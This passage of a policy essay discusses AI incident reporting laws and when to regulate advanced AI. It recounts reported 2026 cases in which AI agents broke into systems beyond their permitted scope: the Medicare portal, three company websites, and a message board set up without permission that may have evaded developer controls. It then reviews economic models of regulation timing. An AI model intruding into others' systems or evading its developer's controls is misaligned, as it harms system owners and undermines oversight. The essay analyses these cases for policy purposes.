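Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's agents set up a message board without permission, which could count as evading the company's controls, but they did it during a test of their hacking ability. A lawyer for California could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but would still have to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

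The break-in may not have been a "serious incident" under the EU's binding definition either. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office anyway.

The other incidents fit even less well. The agents that got into an Australian government portal and three companies' websites physically harmed no one and, as far as anyone has reported, did not deceive their developers. A nuclear rule on this model would not have required a report on the 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant.

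Outsiders cannot yet check how California's law works in practice. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a state portal, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The first yearly summary, with company names removed, is due on 1 January 2027.

### Australia's Medicare portal

The most damaging delay of 2026 involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November.

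On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get into a health agency's data. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way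 too long’*). OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have shared early findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI's first known record of the breach came 54 days after it. No reporting deadline would have shortened those 54 days, since deadlines start when a company finds out. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the other 29 days, but only if its definition covered the incident. California's act would not have helped, because it does not require a company to tell the owner of a hacked system.

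The breach exposed no patient records that anyone knows of, but it led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. It also strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government wants to introduce in 2027. This is some evidence that slow disclosure makes regulation more likely. But the breach would have embarrassed the government even if OpenAI had reported it quickly, and officials were also slow to pass on the news.

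### Google's unannounced test

Google's incident began in May, when a test run by the security company Irregular let Gemini onto the open internet, apparently because the test was set up wrongly (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies, but it reportedly took no information.

Google confirmed the testing incident in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months, but about four months had passed since the test, so they may be counting from when Google found out. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few big AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

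According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, Google called this "mistaken identity" rather than "misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Gemini had misidentified the websites as part of the exercise, and it stopped each time.

That may well be true, and it makes the incident less alarming than OpenAI's, but it is a poor reason not to report it. The owner of a website has much the same interest in knowing about an intruder whatever the intruder believed. A reporting rule based on a model's motives would also let the developer decide which incidents count, when researchers often disagree about why a model did something.

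### The EU's questions

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that Commission officials were in talks with the two companies about their models' break-ins by 31 July. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

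Accounts differ on whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU "is investigating" both companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Bloomberg had just reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January.

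Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate in three stages, beginning with requests for information and moving on to evaluations of the model. A request is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but the EU can fine a company for refusing to answer or for giving misleading answers.

Formal proceedings could also fail, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers think this exemption covers tests of unreleased models. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

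These incidents are only weak evidence that disclosure makes EU scrutiny more likely, though a company might draw that conclusion. Bloomberg's report concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which announced their incidents, and not Google, whose incident became public through a newspaper. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public before OpenAI came forward, Google's incident came out later and seems to have been milder, and Virkkunen's description of the first requests could easily include Google. The evidence will be stronger if the EU eventually fines OpenAI and Anthropic for what they disclosed and never questions Google.

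### Choices for a better system

The most useful change would be to extend the three state laws to near misses, with a simple category such as any case in which a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three websites, without a debate about what the model intended. A duty to report every episode of unwanted behaviour might backfire, because a state office would receive tens of thousands of reports and probably read very few.

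Confidentiality is harder for AI than for aviation. A pilot's report is one of thousands, so removing the name usually hides who sent it. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so anyone who follows the industry could tell which one had reported hundreds of its agents attacking a website. The nuclear institute is a closer parallel, because its members know who had each failure and keep it among themselves. But American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded it, while AI companies compete for the same customers and would worry about revealing their methods. A neutral body could partly address this by sharing the fault and the fix but not how the company had trained the model.

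Immunity for companies that report incidents should probably be narrow. The EU's reporting template says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that is not a promise to waive fines. California's act offers no immunity either. A legislature could copy the FAA's terms and waive fines for inadvertent failures that a company reports promptly and fixes. Victims should still be able to sue. Southwest's case suggests that the waiver should also lapse if the company carries on as before, and that someone other than its usual inspector should check whether it has.

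A reporting system can keep early reports confidential and publish them later. Other hackers could learn from immediate publication how to get into a government portal before anyone has repaired it, so the portal's owner should hear first. After the repair, there is much less reason for secrecy. California's yearly summary may be too thin to help, because a rival developer would not learn what to fix from a count of incidents without names or causes. Full accounts of the serious cases, published after a delay of perhaps a few months, would be more useful. The public could also use them to see which events were minor, which nobody could do with the 691 gene-therapy reports.

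Someone also has to investigate the incidents. The Hugging Face inquiry shows that investigators picked by a company don't always produce a whitewash, but OpenAI could have chosen less demanding ones or none at all. California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the act does not give it a team of accident investigators or the power to demand a company's records. The EU's AI Office can demand records, but it also imposes the fines, so AI companies are in much the same position as the pilots who would not confess to the FAA in 1975.

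## When to pass AI safety rules: before a serious incident or after it

Three American states and the EU passed laws on the most advanced AI models before AI had caused any accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Legislators still have to decide on stricter measures, such as licences, compulsory tests and limits on development. They could pass these before a serious accident, or wait and use what they learn from one to identify the danger.

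### Acting early

An early-2025 article in Just Security argues for acting early, partly to protect the AI industry. It compares AI with nuclear power and warns that one large disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring heavy regulation. To prevent this, it recommends that the American government run a central system for reporting AI incidents and keep experts who can test advanced models. It also recommends that officials and companies agree in advance on who does what in an emergency.

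The article cites figures linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. That probably overstates the accident's effect, since American orders had collapsed years earlier. If accidents do less damage to an industry than the article assumes, there is less backlash to prevent. But its proposals impose a small enough burden to be worth adopting just to prevent accidents.

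A better reason to act early is that a technology's beneficiaries organise before its victims do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and widely spread. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that worries supporters of early rules.

### Building the capacity to regulate

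In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI while holding back most of the detailed rules. They don't trust the market to keep AI safe, because competition pushes companies to hurry and the worst harms would fall on outsiders. They also reject the precautionary principle, because a government that is unsure what the danger is can't tell which activity to restrict.

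They propose that governments collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, and share what they find with close allies. Their main reason for starting now is that institutions take years to build. The history of gene therapy supports this argument, since the FDA already had the power to suspend trials when Jesse Gelsinger died.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies. This is doubtful, because the measures include compulsory government testing, which could delay a product. Officials also may not use their capacity to act, as the mild official response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests, so some duties probably have to apply automatically.

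In practice, Winter and Bullock recommend much the same things as the Just Security article. The larger disagreement is with people who want strict limits now and with people who want to wait.

### Waiting for evidence

Economics offers a developed argument against strict early rules. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a model with these assumptions:

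- There are two competing versions of a new technology, and two periods.
- Each version is either harmless or does a fixed amount of harm. The chance that it is harmful is at most 50%.
- People find out whether a version is harmful only by using it.
- Successful research improves a version by one fixed step per period. The harm outweighs the benefit of one step but not of two.
- Users can switch versions freely between periods.

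Suppose a version of the technology has a probability μ of being harmful, and a share I of the economy uses it in the first period without any harm appearing. The probability that it is harmful then falls to μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ]. If μ is 40% and half the economy uses it, the probability falls to 25%. A government that bans the technology from the start doesn't get this information.

Now suppose each step of improvement is worth 10, and one version turns out to cause harm of 15. After one step, using this version causes a net harm of 5, so nobody should use it. After two steps, using it produces a net benefit of 5. A ban on its use removes the incentive to do the research that would make it worth using. A tax equal to the harm discourages use after one step but allows it after two.

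Making companies pay for harm afterwards works at least as well as the tax. Gans assumes the government can tax only a version it knows to be harmful, whereas a company that expects to pay damages also has to consider harms nobody has proved yet. Banning research is the worst of the four policies, because people keep using the harmful version while nobody improves it.

The ranking depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 25, even the improved version would cause a net harm of 5, and Gans accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for a ban. Liability also works poorly for disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay. In the model, damages can't exceed the value the technology produced.

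The model also leaves out most of what makes timing difficult. In the model, users can switch freely, so the technology never becomes entrenched. The government responds calmly to bad news, so it never passes a law in a crisis. The model is therefore a better guide to frequent, moderate harms, such as bad medical advice, than to a catastrophe.

In an extension, Gans assumes researchers can discover harms in the laboratory, which strengthens the case for investigating a technology before people use it. This version may fit AI better, since several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were testing their own models.

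### Waiting with a draft ready

Another option is to write the law now and try to pass it after a warning shot. Birkland's work and the Franklin Institute's draft boiler law both suggest that ready-made proposals have an advantage after a disaster.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes how the atomic bomb made politicians take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed extreme. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The plan was detailed and well timed, but it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it.

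A draft may also be poorly suited to the accident that happens, as Kefauver's drug bill was to thalidomide. General powers, such as the authority to halt a model's use during an investigation, would suit more kinds of accident than detailed technical rules. Drafting requires very few resources and is compatible with all the other positions, but on its own it does nothing to prevent the first accident.

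### Banning the most dangerous development

Supporters of a ban include Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Nate Soares. Their best argument is that some mistakes may leave nobody able to correct them. If so, there is no point in waiting for evidence from an accident.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the common objection that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state. It argues that ordinary institutions have held back frightening technologies for about fifty years at a time. Its examples include biological weapons, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also argues that stopping an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, because many countries can copy a technology that few could have invented.

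Some of these examples are weak. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on making them, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The essay also attributes the long pause in American reactor construction to regulation, but weak demand and expensive borrowing contributed a lot. Few companies could expect large profits from geoengineering, whereas companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so a ban on advanced AI would face much stronger resistance. A ban would probably have its best chance if governments controlled the most advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make.

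### International rules: too early or too late

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that early international rules are weak because states can't agree. Nobody yet knows much about the technology's risks and benefits, so governments expect different things from it. The few countries that hold most of the technology also want freedom to profit from it, while the rest want protection or a share. States therefore usually settle for non-binding guidelines.

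Agreement gets easier as the technology spreads and people understand it better. But by then, industries and government agencies have formed around existing practice. Governments mostly turn the old guidelines into binding law without changing what they require. International rules will often "either be too early or too late", as Rabitz writes in a summary of the article.

Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, is at the early stage. The World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes are not binding, and the United States has resisted rules that might burden its companies.

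Nuclear safety is at the late stage, and even Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, barely changed the content of the international rules. Governments signed two treaties within months of the accident and a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, but these largely gave legal force to existing voluntary standards. The convention has weak rules on reporting and compliance, and no clear duty to close unsafe reactors.

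Rabitz offers these two cases as illustrations, and they can't show how common the pattern is. Governments dislike foreign inspectors whether a technology is new or old, so lock-in may not be needed to explain the nuclear treaties. Rabitz also mentions older research that found that cooperation on some problems is easier when a few powerful states can create and maintain the rules. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement between them might be possible sooner than Rabitz's theory suggests.

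If Rabitz is right, the wording of today's voluntary AI commitments matters more than it seems, because negotiators may copy it into a later treaty. The theory applies less to national laws, since one legislature can act alone, as the EU's did with the AI Act.

### A speed limit that moves

Governments can also limit how fast a technology grows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company whose technology is either good or bad for society. People learn which it is partly by using it on a larger scale and partly as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator. It also has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure. Nobody can reverse an expansion.

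They prove that the regulator's best policy is to cap how far the company may expand in each period, and to raise the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. This policy is best in the sense that it gives society the highest guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants.

If the company wants to expand faster than is good for society, the cap stops it. If a company that is unusually keen to expand stays below the cap, it probably has bad news or expects some, and society gains from its caution. Among the rules that give the same guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway.

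Gans reaches a different conclusion from Koh and Sanguanmoo, largely because the two papers make different assumptions about whether society can undo its mistakes. Each assumption is realistic for some AI models. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so paying for harm afterwards may be good enough for many of its risks. Developers can't recall an open model, which makes a cautious cap more attractive. The cap needs a regulator that can measure how far a technology has expanded and judge the evidence well.

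### A worked example

These invented numbers help show what the choice depends on. Suppose a government that waits faces a 30% chance of a serious AI incident over 20 years, and the incident would do 30 units of harm. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that legislators respond with a crisis law that does another 120 units. An early rule does 20 units of harm but cuts the chance of an incident to 20% and the chance of a crisis law after an incident to 25%.

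| | Wait | Act early | Act early, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Incident | 30% × 30 = 9 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 6 |
| Crisis law | 30% × 50% × 120 = 18 | 20% × 25% × 120 = 6 | 6 |
| Expected total | 27 | 32 | 17 |

Waiting costs less than acting early if the early rule stays at its full cost. But if a review cuts the rule's cost to 5 without weakening it, acting early costs much less than waiting. The comparison also depends on the chance of an incident. If that chance is 50% when waiting and 35% when acting early, waiting costs 45 and acting early costs 41, even without a review.

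The best time to pass AI safety rules depends on whether early rules reduce accidents and backlash. There is fairly good evidence that some rules, such as the 1852 steamboat act, reduce accidents. The evidence that early rules reduce backlash is much weaker. Europe's 1990 approval law, for example, did not prevent the 1999 moratorium on genetically modified crops.

If the early rule makes incidents rarer but doesn't calm legislators afterwards, acting early leads to a loss of 38 without the review and 23 with it. Acting early is therefore still better than waiting, but only if the review makes the rule less burdensome. If the rule neither makes incidents rarer nor calms legislators, acting early is worse than waiting even with the review, because the loss is then 32.

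A cost of 5 is also optimistic. If the rule costs 1 a year, a review after three years would have to cut the yearly cost by nearly 90% to bring the 20-year total down to 5. Halving the yearly cost is more realistic and gives a total of 23.5, which is still less than the cost of waiting.

The example leaves out catastrophe. Suppose waiting also carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing 5,000, and the early rule reduces that chance to 0.8%. The expected cost is then 77 for waiting and 72 for acting early, even with the rule at its full cost, so a small disagreement about a very unlikely disaster can outweigh everything else in the table.

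### Keeping an early law correctable

A sunset clause ended Switzerland's ten-year ban on new reactors on schedule, but such clauses do little to end a law that an organised group wants to keep. In 1957 the US Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and set the law to expire after ten years. It has extended the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another forty years.

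Useful laws can also expire by accident. A 2015 American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025 during a budget deadlock, and Congress didn't revive it until November. For AI, it would make sense to put an end date on expensive restrictions, such as licences, but not on incident reporting, which costs less and provides the evidence for judging the other rules.

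A *scheduled review* leaves the law in force while reviewers check whether it works. This avoids accidental expiry, but legislators can ignore the findings. A review is more useful if the law specifies what evidence the reviewers will need and requires the government to respond by a set date.

*Thresholds that an agency can update* address the narrower problem of outdated definitions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to about $31 million by 2029. Within a few years, the bill would therefore have stopped covering models as powerful as the ones it was written for.

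Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can change without a new statute. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can adjust the computing threshold unless Parliament or the member states object. Under California's current law, a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European method is faster, but it makes it easier for a government to quietly exempt a favoured company. Requiring officials to publish reasons for each change would reduce that risk.

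A serious objection is that the industry may capture these reviews, since AI companies know more about their models than any reviewer does and can afford more lobbyists. According to research by Kamminga, cited by Rabitz, the international nuclear safety rules have weaknesses because they followed the industry's preferences. Large companies can also use their influence over a review to keep a strict rule that burdens smaller rivals.

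Reviewers would be harder to capture if they had their own technical staff, access to incident reports and a duty to publish their evidence. Some risk of capture would remain, but companies also lobby over laws that have no scheduled review, and there is then less public evidence to contradict them.

### If there is no time to correct mistakes

A review after three years comes too late to help if AI becomes uncontrollable in two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a limited delay could improve safety. The paper builds on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. Even that cap would allow each company to create a risk of about 11% over a year.

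In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work. The government can accept 12 months of delay before a rival catches up, so the company has 30 months in all. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can't meet both the cap and the deadline, even if it spends all 30 months on safety research alone.

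Gan finds that doing safety research before developing more capable models can work well. Computing power quadruples every year in Gan's scenario, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. One version of this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% but gives customers 13% less value over five years.

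These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The scenario still shows why a pause is not automatically safe. If a company stops developing models but learns little about controlling them, the models already in use remain dangerous, and the same risks return when development resumes.

If events could move this fast, legislators can't rely on passing or amending a law in time. The EU's reform of its gene-editing rules took eight years. Officials would need to have the legal authority beforehand to stop a dangerous model immediately, as the FDA can stop a drug trial. An order to stop a model could expire after, say, 90 days unless a court or the legislature extended it. The time limit would reduce the damage from a false alarm, but the order would not help if a model had already escaped everyone's control.

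### Where the historical analogies fail

AI changes much faster than the technologies in the historical cases. A reactor can take ten years to build and run for sixty, so a nuclear ban that lasts thirty years affects perhaps one generation of plants. AI companies replace their leading models within months. An AI rule that lasted thirty years would have to cover dozens of generations of models, most of which lawmakers could not have imagined when they wrote it.

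AI also has far more uses than a reactor or a modified soybean. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison often raise this point, along with the leading role of private companies in AI and the lack of agreement about its risks. Because so many industries use AI, a general ban is less likely than a ban on nuclear power was.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the right historical model for regulating AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can track, governments could regulate it somewhat like nuclear technology. Genetic engineering is a better model if AI is dangerous but widely accessible, and the internet is a better model if it poses few risks. Vermeer says objects are much easier to control than information, which is why many proposals focus on chips.

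The ease of copying AI models also affects which mistakes are hard to undo. A nuclear industry is slow to rebuild after a ban, but an AI company could probably resume work fairly quickly after a year's delay if it kept its staff and chips. The release of a dangerous open model is permanent. This is a reason to restrict the release of such models earlier than the nuclear record alone would suggest, though a very long restriction could still drive researchers away.

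The most important difference between AI and the historical cases may be that some harms from AI might be unrecoverable. After every accident in those cases, including Chernobyl, governments were still able to investigate and change the law. These cases can therefore show how societies learn from disasters they survive, but they provide no evidence about a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it.
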